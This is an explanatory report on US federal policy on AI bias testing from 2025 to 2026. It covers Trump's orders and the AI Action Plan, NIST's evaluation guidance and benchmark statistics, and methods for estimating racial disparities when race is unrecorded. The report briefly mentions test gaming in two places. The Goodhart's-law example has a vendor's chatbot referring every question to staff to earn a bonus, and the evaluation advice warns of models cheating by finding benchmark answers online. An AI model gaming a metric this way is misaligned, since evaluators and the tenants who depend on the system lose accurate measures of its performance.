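Trump argued that disparate impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. He wrote that this leads employers to balance their numbers by race instead of hiring on merit, and to avoid useful job tests for fear of lawsuits. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* accuses him of fundamentally misunderstanding the law. The coalition also objects that he pushed agencies to ask courts to lift settlements the agencies had already won.

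Trump overstated the presumption, at least in employment, where an employer whose selection rates differ can still win by showing that its method is job-related and necessary. His point about incentives is stronger, because an employer can satisfy the four-fifths rule without helping anyone in the disadvantaged group, as in the warehouse example.

The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Education, which did the same in July 2026. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the statute that covers employment. A president cannot repeal a statute, so a rejected job applicant can still sue on that basis.

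The order does not mention AI or NIST, and its effect on measurement is indirect. A company has less reason to calculate selection rates for each group if no federal agency is likely to ask for them.

### What the Action Plan told NIST to remove

Trump published his AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to the copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan instructs NIST to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The stated reasons are that developers should build AI with freedom of expression in mind, and that AI the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

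The instruction does not include the words "bias", "fairness" or "discrimination", so its effect depends on how broadly NIST reads it. The clearest match in version 1.0 is the category Govern 3, under which organisations should prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks. NIST could delete that category and leave Measure 2.11, on evaluating fairness and bias, unchanged.

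On a broader reading, NIST would also have to rewrite its explanation of why fairness matters. The framework's executive summary warns that AI without proper controls can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes for individuals and communities". NIST could keep the point by replacing "inequitable" with "discriminatory", or it could drop the sentence. Removing the subject entirely would be harder, because Congress required the framework to include common definitions of fairness and bias.

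The Generative AI Profile gives much more attention to misinformation and environmental costs than the framework does, with a separate entry for each. The Plan names only the framework, so NIST must also decide whether the instruction extends to the Profile.

Elsewhere in the Plan, Trump gave NIST more measurement work. He asked it to write guidelines for federal agencies to test their own AI systems, including for "compliance with existing law", which covers the civil rights statutes. He also asked it to help measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare and farming. And he told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and CAISI tested for this in its DeepSeek evaluation.

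### Ideological bias in federal purchases

On the day he published the Plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

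Trump gave three examples of what had gone wrong. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. Another had refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but had done so for other races. A third had asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. At a summit that day, he said, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Michigan Public, 2025). The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) called the order's implications for black communities "deeply concerning".

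The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the principles on 11 December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, required them to obtain four things from a vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the product;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

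An agency that wants more evidence can ask for the instructions built into the model, the vendor's own bias tests and its benchmark scores. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

Vought's purchasing rules exempt work on test methods and standards meant for general use. NIST can therefore develop a test for differences between groups without applying the rules to it, but the rules do apply to any language model that NIST buys.

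The main weakness is that vendors can supply their own evidence. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) of the Center for AI and Digital Policy welcomed the aim of neutral AI but objected that vendors benefit from the results of the tests they run. Hickok also criticised the policy for requiring agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply its Grok model to the government for 42 cents per agency, so Grok could stay in use on the old terms until about March 2027.

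Grok was a good test of whether the administration would apply its principles evenly. Hickok and other campaigners told the budget office that Grok's output had promoted a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. Both failures concern factual accuracy, which the order explicitly protects. According to Hickok, the administration continued to expand Grok's use.

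Vought also told agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report violations, so her complaint that user reports go to the vendor instead of the government is only partly right. Members of the public have no guarantee of a similar process for reporting biased answers from a government chatbot.

### Measuring slant and measuring group differences

Vought gives "prompt pairs" on political topics as his example of a bias test. A tester writes two requests that differ only in their politics, such as one for a speech supporting a tax increase and one for a speech opposing it, and compares the answers.

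Suppose a tester tries 500 pairs. The chatbot fulfils both requests in 440 pairs, neither in 20, only the left-wing request in 30 and only the right-wing request in 10. It favours the left by (30 − 10) / 500, or 4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.5 to 6.5 points.

Refusals are easy to count, but judging whether the chatbot writes better speeches for one side requires people, who have political views. Someone also has to choose the topics. Equal treatment is not always the right standard, because a model that presents both sides of a factual question as equally sound is neutral but untruthful if the evidence strongly favours one side.

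A test for group differences requires different material, because prompt pairs about taxes would not reveal them. Suppose a federal agency uses the same chatbot to answer questions about disability benefits. The tester needs questions with known correct answers, and has to phrase them as different groups of claimants would. If the chatbot gives wrong answers to 6 per cent of questions in standard American English and 14 per cent of the same questions in African American English, claimants who use African American English are getting worse service.

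Smith and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested ChatGPT in a similar way with ten varieties of English. For varieties other than standard American and British English, they found comprehension 9 per cent lower, demeaning content 25 per cent worse and condescension 15 per cent worse. Smith does not give the baseline rates, so readers cannot tell how common demeaning answers were. But the study supports her objection to the new consortium terms. She argues that researchers can measure such differences whatever their politics, and that calling the research ideological is itself a political position.

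The two ideas of bias overlap. Trump's order counts discrimination by race or sex as a fault in a model, and his example about images of white people involves a model treating groups differently. A tester could measure that difference by making the same request for each race and counting refusals, a test many of his critics would accept.

They are more likely to disagree about representation. In another study Smith describes, women appeared in only 16 per cent of the pictures that image generators made of financial analysts, although women hold 43.9 per cent of those jobs in the United States. A developer who raised the share to 44 per cent would make the pictures reflect the profession more accurately. But the order also lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" as a fault, and does not specify whether correcting a distortion counts as manipulation. The altered pictures of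 Vikings are an easier case because the adjustment made them less accurate.

Trump also objected to models that incorporate concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". In Special Publication 1270, NIST had used human bias and systemic bias as two of its three categories to explain where errors come from. The order does not prohibit that analysis, since it doesn't tell a chatbot what to say, but it makes the vocabulary politically awkward for a federal agency.

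### The revision and NIST's other documents

NIST is still revising the AI RMF. In August 2026 it described a new version as in progress on its resource centre, where it repeated the Action Plan's instruction above the text of version 1.0. By early December, more than 16 months after Trump published the Plan, NIST does not appear to have released a public draft, so version 1.0, with its passages on fairness and equity, remains the current edition. In June NIST's framework page still linked to the Playbook and the Generative AI Profile, which both include advice on measuring bias.

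The delay matters outside NIST because some state laws refer to its documents. Where a law relies on the latest version, NIST could change a company's legal obligations by editing the document. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House says its general reason for revising AI policy is to lead the world "without burdening innovators with unnecessary regulation". That reason applies weakly to a voluntary framework, except where a state has given it legal force.

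NIST has changed other names and terms more quickly. On 29 May 2026 it renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "Safety Institute", and invited new members. Its deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, said the aim was to encourage "more extraordinary AI technological innovations". Existing members had to sign an amendment to their agreements. NIST said much of the earlier work would continue, but outsiders will find that hard to check. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency had published no records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

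The consortium's six new task groups show that searching for particular words is a poor way to find out what NIST measures. One group, called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, will work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organisation, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and resistance to attack. NIST kept "bias" in the group's name and "misinformation" in its task ten months after the Action Plan. But the group's purpose is to make language models reliable for intelligence analysis, and NIST's description does not mention differences between groups of people. Another task group will develop annotation tools for ARIA, which could support comparisons between groups of people if NIST collected the necessary information about testers.

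The switch to "super intelligence" is more clearly a change in wording alone. In a bulletin of 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems", which it would previously have called AI agents, and the methods of attack are the same under either name.

There is less evidence that NIST has changed what it measures. The 2025 consortium terms removed a request for work on discrimination, and CAISI began to test models for Chinese political claims. Both changes redirect effort, but neither ended the face recognition programme's published comparisons between demographic groups, and Congress has not removed NIST's duty to support standards for bias testing.

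The Education Department went further and withdrew its own Biden-era guidance on AI bias in schools in December 2026, according to *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026). *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* (Modan, 2026) reports that this document was one of the 118. The department said it wanted to curb federal overreach, while an expert told Modan's publication that schools would be confused. Schools must still obey the civil rights statutes, but they have lost federal advice on how to avoid breaking them when they use AI.

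### Staff and budget

NIST needs people to run tests, so staff cuts could reduce its work on bias even if it kept all its documents. Fortune (2025) reported in February that the agency was expected to lose staff, including at the AI Safety Institute. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the magazine that closing the institute would not help American AI companies compete and would set back work on safe, effective products.

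The following month, Biometric Update cited reports that NIST was preparing to lay off 497 employees, including 74 postdoctoral researchers. Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, compared the administration's policy to a Trojan horse, saying its message about American leadership hid the dismantling of federal support.

The figure of 497 jobs comes from a reported plan, not a count of people who left. Much of the plan concerned the CHIPS programme, which supports semiconductor manufacturing and research. It included 57 per cent of the programme's incentives staff and 67 per cent of its research staff. These figures therefore do not show how many AI testers NIST lost, or how many of them worked on bias.

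These budget figures do not show whether NIST can still do as much work on bias as it did in 2024. Congress authorised sums for NIST's AI work only through fiscal 2025, and CAISI's $10 million for 2026 was not for the Information Technology Laboratory. A comparison would require the laboratory's staffing and spending on bias work for each year since 2024.

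## 2025 to 2026: guidance on designing and analysing evaluations

While the administration was changing what NIST should look for in AI systems, NIST was writing guidance on how to design an evaluation and how much to conclude from the results. Most of it applies to any quality a tester wants to measure, so it could help an employer compare error rates between groups or a laboratory test a model's mathematical ability.

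### Zero drafts of standards

In its zero drafts project, NIST writes a full proposal for a standard before handing it to the private bodies that negotiate standards. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards group, explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that people involved in the work kept telling NIST they needed some standards as soon as possible and a much wider range of experts taking part. Doing both is hard because a more varied committee usually takes longer to agree. NIST therefore gathers opinions before the formal negotiation from anyone who sends an email or organises a listening session.

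NIST offered four topics and chose two, TEVV and the public documentation of models and data sets. According to NIST, it published a draft on documentation in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. At the end of July, the TEVV draft was still the outline from 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that the renamed NIST AI Consortium has had a task group for the TEVV draft since May 2026. Formal negotiation had therefore not begun 16 months after NIST announced the project, although the preparation may save time later.

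### The TEVV outline and its critics

In its 2025 outline, NIST describes how an organisation should turn its objectives into requirements it can check and then choose methods that suit those requirements, without prescribing particular tests. Mistakes in these steps can make a careful test useless. For example, a company that wants to know whether a system is secure might test only the model and miss weaknesses in the computers that run it.

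NIST gives several reasons why testing parts separately, as engineers usually do to manage a complicated product, works poorly for AI. Nobody can readily analyse the inside of a large model, and its unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to reason about the other software that depends on it. People also affect the results, so a system that works well in one evaluation may do worse where staff use it differently.

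Evaluators can borrow methods from the social sciences, such as interviews and surveys. To measure user satisfaction, for example, an evaluator could ask users how satisfied they were, or could count things a computer can record, such as repeated questions. The counts are easier to reproduce but leave out much of what satisfaction means. NIST wants evaluators to report what they could not measure, how uncertain their results are and why they chose their methods.

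NIST's examples of typical requirements are security, physical safety, preventing misuse, privacy, quality, and performance and efficiency. Fairness is not among them. NIST also warns that evaluation may never fully settle some heavily debated questions, including some about ethical behaviour. This applies to the choice between competing measures of fairness, but evaluators can count a system's errors for each group without making that choice.

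The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) supported the effort on behalf of developers of advanced AI. TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, praised NIST for not mandating methods but wanted red teaming moved from an appendix into the main text, arguing that deliberate attacks reveal risks that standard tests miss. It also asked for a library of mathematically defined standard metrics for fairness and other qualities, so that organisations could compare vendors' results.

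The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) made eight requests, including more attention to red teaming and AI agents. All eight also appear in TechNet's letter, so the two letters may not be independent evidence of what companies need. Both groups wanted the standard to support continuous monitoring after release. TechNet complained that the outline did not explicitly recommend this. NIST had written that plans "may need to include continuous evaluation", which permits monitoring without making it the normal practice.

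Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts over two million AI models, was more concerned with the quality of the tests. It wanted rules for finding benchmark questions that have leaked into training data and for retiring benchmarks on which most models score near the maximum. It cited research in which about 3 per cent of benchmark questions could be retrieved from public sources and performance fell by 15 per cent without the leaks. Leaks in 3 per cent of questions can change a total score by at most 3 percentage points, so the 15 per cent presumably refers to the leaked questions alone. A small leak could still change the order of two models with similar scores.

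### Building an evaluation with TEVV-Athlon

The TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026, NIST AI 200-2, gives organisations a method for building their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with one-size-fits-all tests. According to NIST, an organisation tests a system through "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. In the example below, an event is an occasion on which people try the system, a tool is an instrument for collecting or scoring results, and a block is a quality such as correctness.

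Suppose a city housing office is considering a chatbot that answers tenants' questions in English and Spanish. It would go through the four stages as follows:

1. Articulate and organize: the office decides what it needs to know. It wants tenants to get correct answers, equally often in both languages, and it wants the chatbot to pass emergencies such as gas leaks to a person.
2. Define and construct: the office chooses three blocks, which are correctness, emergencies and equal service. One event is a scripted test of 200 past questions, 20 of them about emergencies, in both languages. The other is a trial in which 60 tenants ask their own questions. The tools are an answer key written by housing officers and a questionnaire for the tenants.
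3. Apply and measure: the chatbot gets 184 of the scripted questions right in English and 170 in Spanish. It passes on all 20 emergencies in English but only 17 in Spanish. In the trial, 51 tenants think they received a correct answer, but the officers find that only 44 did.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: the office works out what these results support and what the tests left out.

In the scripted test, the chatbot got 20 questions right only in English and 6 right only in Spanish. The gap is 7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 12), so the Spanish service is very probably worse. The English result for emergencies offers limited reassurance, because a chatbot that missed one emergency in ten would still pass all 20 emergency questions about 12 per cent of the time. Tenants overstated the chatbot's correctness in the questionnaire, much as ARIA's field testers overlooked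 spoilers that annotators found. The office might therefore delay the launch until the vendor has corrected the Spanish answers, then test again with more emergencies. It should also record that it tested no other languages.

The office found the gap because it had made equal service one of its objectives. Another office could follow the same four stages without comparing results between languages, and report that the chatbot answered 88.5 per cent of questions correctly.

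### When a score becomes a target

Marks (2026) writes in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that NIST's draft discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one when people make it a target. For example, if the housing office promised the vendor a bonus if the chatbot referred every emergency in the test to staff, the vendor could earn it by making the chatbot refer every question to them.

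NIST recommends using several kinds of evaluation together and testing under real conditions. In the example, the emergency score would be perfect, but the trial would show that tenants were still waiting for staff.

Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, applies the warning to the framework itself, saying that companies may come to treat finishing a TEVV-Athlon as the goal, even if they tested the wrong thing. He suggests asking what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose their measurements, what limited the results and what they did not test. A manager can ask these questions without being a statistician, but may need a statistician to judge the answers.

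### Advice on automated benchmarks

CAISI has written more specific advice for benchmarks that a computer can run and score. NIST released this advice, AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective but considers them useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. It asked commenters which practices were already established and which were still emerging.

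In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University drew CAISI's attention to their work on the reliability of AI agents. An average score gives little information about reliability. An agent that completes 80 per cent of its tasks might succeed at the same tasks every time, or it might fail each task on one attempt in five. In the first case, an employer could keep the agent away from the tasks it fails, but in the second, somebody would have to check all its work.

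### Two meanings of accuracy

The same distinction affects how far a benchmark score applies to questions outside the benchmark. NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, as a finished report in February 2026. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of the kind that the set represents.

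Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about tax law, ten times each. The model gets the same 80 right every time and the other 20 wrong every time. Its accuracy is 80 per cent under both definitions, but the uncertainty differs between them.

A tester who treats the 1,000 answers as independent would calculate a standard error of:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

But the answers are not independent, because nine of the ten answers to each question merely repeat the first. The tester has learned about only 100 questions. For the wider set of tax questions, the standard error is the standard deviation of the questions' scores divided by the square root of the number of questions:

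0.40 / √100 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the wider set therefore runs from about 72 to 88 per cent, instead of 77.5 to 82.5.

The figure of 1.3 points is also wrong for the 100 given questions, but here it is too high. The model's answers never varied, so the estimated standard error for its accuracy on those questions is zero. The table compares this model with two others that also have an accuracy of 80 per cent, and gives approximate standard errors in percentage points.

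| How the model answers | All answers treated as independent | These 100 questions | The wider set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 questions always right, 20 always wrong | 1.3 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 60 questions always right, 40 right half the time | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Every question right 80 per cent of the time | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The usual calculation is correct only for the third model, for which every question is equally difficult. For the first model, asking each question 100 times would reduce the apparent error from 1.3 points to 0.4 but reveal nothing more about the wider set. The tester would need 400 different questions to halve the error of 4 points.

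This matters when a buyer compares two models. Suppose a rival to the first model also gives consistent answers and gets 85 questions right, including 12 that the first model missed, but misses 7 that the first model got right. The rival is clearly better on these 100 questions, but on the wider set it could be anywhere from about 4 points worse to 14 points better. NIST notes that some real pairs of models may also differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider set.

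The same mistake could make a test for bias look more conclusive than it is. An employer might submit each of 50 applications to a hiring program 20 times under a man's name and 20 times under a woman's. The employer would have 1,000 pairs of scores but evidence from only 50 applications.

The calculation for the wider set assumes that the benchmark's questions are like a random sample from that set. If the tax questions left out pensions, the confidence interval would not reflect any weakness in the model's answers about pensions.

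### What a statistical model adds

Keller and colleagues propose analysing benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI testing. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability, *a*, each question has a difficulty, *d*, and the chance of a correct answer, *p*, follows from the difference:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

A model with an ability of 1.5 has an 82 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 38 per cent chance for a question of difficulty 2. The software estimates the abilities and difficulties together from all the answers.

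The researchers tried this method on 22 language models and three public benchmarks. Its accuracy estimates for the wider set were similar to those from ordinary averages, usually with narrower confidence intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies between questions. If those assumptions are wrong, the intervals may be too, although the method provides some ways to check the assumptions.

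The difficulty estimates showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of advanced science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models. Either people and models struggle with different questions, or the labels are inaccurate even for people.

The method also separates differences in scores between questions from inconsistency in answers to the same question. In BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, a set of models averaged about 83 per cent both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table problem more consistently than each logic problem, but their scores varied more between table problems. Repeating a question is therefore more likely to change the answer to a logic problem than to a table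 problem, which someone choosing a model by average score would not know.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026, with the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), NIST returned to its older practice of running all participants' systems on the same hidden data. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes two kinds of participants. Data providers supply a data set that others cannot access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST runs and scores. NIST publishes the results and names the organisation that submitted each model.

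The first three subjects all require a model to interpret images. The table shows the size of each test and the scores of one example model in NIST's *AITE Test Results*. A lower score is better in every test.

| Subject | Task | Trials | Score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Quantum dots | Judge whether an image shows a single dot, a double dot or none | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
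| Human genome | Judge whether a set of genetic variants has the right labels | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety | Judge whether three video frames show evidence of an emergency or similar event | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The genome score gives equal weight to false positives and false negatives. A program that always answered "yes" would have a false positive rate of 1 and a false negative rate of 0, which average 0.5. The example model therefore did slightly worse than a program that ignored the images. The public safety score weights the two errors differently, so a reader needs the weights to interpret it. Its confidence interval is wide, with the upper end more than three times the lower.

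NIST plans to expand from these three tests to hundreds, in four phases. The pace will depend on its capacity and on how many organisations take part, according to its road map (NIST, 2026). NIST will choose early data sets partly by how easy they are to add, which may favour subjects with clear answers over social questions such as fairness in hiring. None of the first three tests compares groups of people.

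AITE's results are comparable but narrow. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new tasks, but says some generalisation may become possible once there are many more tests.

### International advice for outside evaluators

Also in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which advises independent evaluators who run existing benchmarks. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The paper builds on AI 800-2, which it still cites as the January draft.

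The network advises evaluators to write down their purpose and what they intend to measure before they start. In its glossary, it describes preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations, meaning that researchers decide on their methods before collecting data. Evaluators who followed this advice could not pick whichever measure of fairness gave the best result, which NIST's 2022 guidance on bias had left them free to do.

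Much of the advice concerns "capability elicitation", which means adjusting instructions and settings to bring out what a model can do. An evaluator who tries 50 versions of an instruction and reports the best score may have found the one that happened to suit those questions. The network therefore suggests dividing a benchmark into three separate parts:

- two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves;
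- 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for adjusting instructions and settings;
- 20 to 30 per cent for the final score.

This prevents one error but makes the final score less precise. If the tester in the tax example kept 25 of the 100 questions for the final score, the standard error for the wider set would rise from 4 points to about 8. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions in each part usually matters more, so a tester with a very large benchmark could keep more for the final test.

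The network also recommends asking each question several times and keeping complete logs that include the model's version, provider and settings. If another AI model grades the answers, evaluators should compare a representative sample of its grades with human judgements. They should also read transcripts for signs of cheating that an average score would not reveal, such as a model finding the answers online.

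The advice does not cover red teaming, uplift studies or "propensity" tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A test of whether a model tends to favour one group of applicants would probably count as a propensity test, so anyone measuring that kind of bias would have to adapt the advice.

### Flexible guidance and comparable results

If a second city used TEVV-Athlon to test a rival chatbot and reported that it answered 90 per cent of questions correctly, the first housing office could not tell whether this was better than its own 88.5 per cent. Even if both offices had followed NIST's method perfectly, the second city could have chosen easier questions, tested only in English or accepted vaguer answers.

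NIST argues for flexibility much as it did for the AI RMF, saying that AI applications differ too much for one set of requirements. It also argues that testing methods are changing too quickly to fix in a standard. Standards committees are slow to revise, so a detailed standard written now could commit companies to immature methods for years. People also evaluate systems for different reasons. An inspector checking conformity with a standard needs the same test for everybody, while a buyer needs one that resembles its own work. Marks adds that standardisation tends to turn questions into checklist items, and he considers the framework's flexibility part of its value.

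These are good reasons not to prescribe one test for every chatbot, but less convincing reasons to let each organisation invent its own definitions. *CIRCLE* (2026), a proposed framework for studying AI in real use, observes that local evaluations give rich information that is often hard to compare across sites. It proposes that organisations share constructs and metrics while studying their own settings. TechNet's library of metrics would serve the same purpose, although two vendors could still choose different metrics because TechNet wanted a list to choose from instead of a rigid checklist.

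More detailed rules may come from particular industries. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the US Treasury published a version of the AI RMF for financial services in February 2026, with 230 control objectives. Banks have more in common with one another than with housing offices, so it is easier to agree on what they should test. However, a control objective can describe how a bank should manage AI without specifying a measurement that can be compared across banks.

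To make their results comparable, the two housing offices could agree on 100 questions that neither vendor has seen, use the same answer key, and still add whatever local questions they need. Both could report the number of correct answers in each language, the number of attempts per question, and whether the margin of error applies to those questions or to the wider set. NIST's guidance permits all of this, but an office that reports only an average can also claim to have followed it.

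## 2019 to 2026: why discrimination is hard to measure once a system is in use

A housing office that tests a chatbot before using it can write its own questions and ask each one in two languages. Once a system is in use, the organisation that runs it has to look for discrimination in its own records. Those records often leave out people's race, and they cannot show what would have happened to the people the organisation turned away.

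### Missing data on race

Many American organisations do not know the race of the people they serve, and the law prevents some of them from asking. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to treat racial groups fairly but restricts their collection of the information they would need to check whether they do. Most states also do not record race when people register to vote, according to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles.

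Analysts often infer race instead, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of a person's neighbourhood and adjusts for how common the person's surname is in each racial group:

P(race | surname, place) is proportional to P(race | place) × P(surname | race)

If a neighbourhood is 30 per cent black and 70 per cent white, and 0.2 per cent of black people but only 0.05 per cent of white people have a certain surname, multiplying each group's share of the neighbourhood by its rate for the surname gives 0.06 per cent for black residents and 0.035 per cent for white residents. A resident with that surname therefore has a 63 per cent chance of being black. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) gives the real example of someone called Diaz in the postal area 90403, who has an 81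 per cent chance of being Hispanic and a 13 per cent chance of being white.

*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census, which supplies BISG's surname and address data, often undercounts minorities and leaves many of their rarer surnames out of its name files. BISG also assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This is doubtful for a group as broad as "Asian", because families with Indian and Korean surnames tend to live in different places. McCartan and colleagues nevertheless found the probabilities generally accurate. The bigger problem is using them to compare how an organisation treats each group.

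The simplest approach is to assign each person to their most likely group. Suppose these labels are correct for 80 per cent of the people labelled group A and 90 per cent of those labelled group B. If a lender approves 50 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, the approval rate is 48 per cent among people labelled A (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 40) and 41 per cent among people labelled B (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 50). The true gap of 10 points appears as 7. An analyst who knew how accurate the labels were could correct this by dividing the measured gap by 0.7, which is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1.

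That correction works only if labelling errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions. The table shows what can happen otherwise, with 1,000 people under each label.

| Who gets approved | True rates, A and B | Rates by label, A and B | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mislabelled people have the same rate as the rest of their group | 50%, 40% | 48%, 41% | 10 | 7 |
| The rate depends only on neighbourhood, which also determines the label | 50.3%, 39.7% | 52%, 37% | 10.6 | 15 |
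| The 200 members of B mislabelled as A have a rate of only 20% | 50%, 40% | 44%, 45% | 10 | −1 |

In the second case, dividing by 0.7 would increase the overestimate from 15 points to 21. In the third, the lender treats members of group B worst when they live in neighbourhoods that are mainly group A, but the records show almost no gap.

Analysts can use weights instead of labels, counting the person in the earlier example as 0.63 of a black applicant. But a white applicant and a black applicant who are both called Smith and live on the same street get the same weights. If the lender approves the white applicant and rejects the black one, both decisions count equally towards each group's approval rate, so the rates don't reflect the difference in treatment. McCartan and colleagues prove that weighting understates the gap between two groups if one group does worse than the other among people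 who share a surname, a place and any other recorded characteristics.

Weighting works when race affects a decision only through information that the analyst has included. This can be true of a program's decisions if the analyst has all the program's inputs. It is less likely to be true of decisions by a loan officer who meets the applicants, or of a later outcome such as repayment.

The remedy that McCartan and colleagues propose, called BIRDiE, compares surnames within a neighbourhood. It assumes that among people of the same race in the same place, surname has no connection with the outcome. Each surname then provides an equation. If 90 per cent of people with one surname are black and the lender approves 42 per cent of them, and 20 per cent of people with another are black and it approves 56 per cent, then:

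0.9*b* + 0.1*w* = 0.42 and 0.2*b* + 0.8*w* = 0.56

The solution is an approval rate of 40 per cent for black applicants (*b*) and 60 per cent for white ones (*w*). With equal numbers of people under each surname, weighting would have given 45 and 54 per cent, a gap about half the size of the true one.

The researchers tested BIRDiE on voters in North Carolina, who do report their race. The true gap between black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular existing method estimated it at 24.1 points. BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5, reducing the error by about four-fifths. This is strong evidence against the older method, at least for outcomes closely tied to race.

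BIRDiE's assumption fails if employers or lenders react to surnames themselves, a kind of discrimination an analyst might be looking for. It can also fail if surnames reveal national origin within a racial group. BIRDiE would not help measure discrimination against disabled people, since surnames and addresses are poor indicators of disability. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), a paper on health care data, calls people's own reports the gold standard. Where the law allows, an organisation can ask for these reports and hide the answers from decision-makers, but the people who decline to answer may differ from those who agree.

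### Small groups

Even with perfect data on race, an analyst needs enough people to distinguish a real difference from chance. By the usual standards, a test should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately:

n = 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average of the two groups' rates and *d* is the difference between them. Detecting the difference between selection rates of 50 and 40 per cent takes about 390 people per group, but detecting the difference between 5 and 4 per cent takes about 6,700, although the ratio between the rates is the same. An employer that hires one applicant in 20 could therefore exclude many qualified people for years before its records provided clear evidence.

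Uncertain data on race makes discrimination even harder to detect. If labelling errors shrink the measured gap between groups from 10 points to 7, the analyst needs about twice as many people to detect it.

Groups defined by more than one trait are even smaller. If 12 per cent of applicants are black, half of those are women and a fifth of those women are over 55, older black women make up 1.2 per cent of the total. An employer would need about 32,500 applicants to have 390 older black women among them. Comparing them with all other applicants would roughly halve the number of older black women needed, because the comparison group is so large, but the employer would still need nearly 17,000 applicants.

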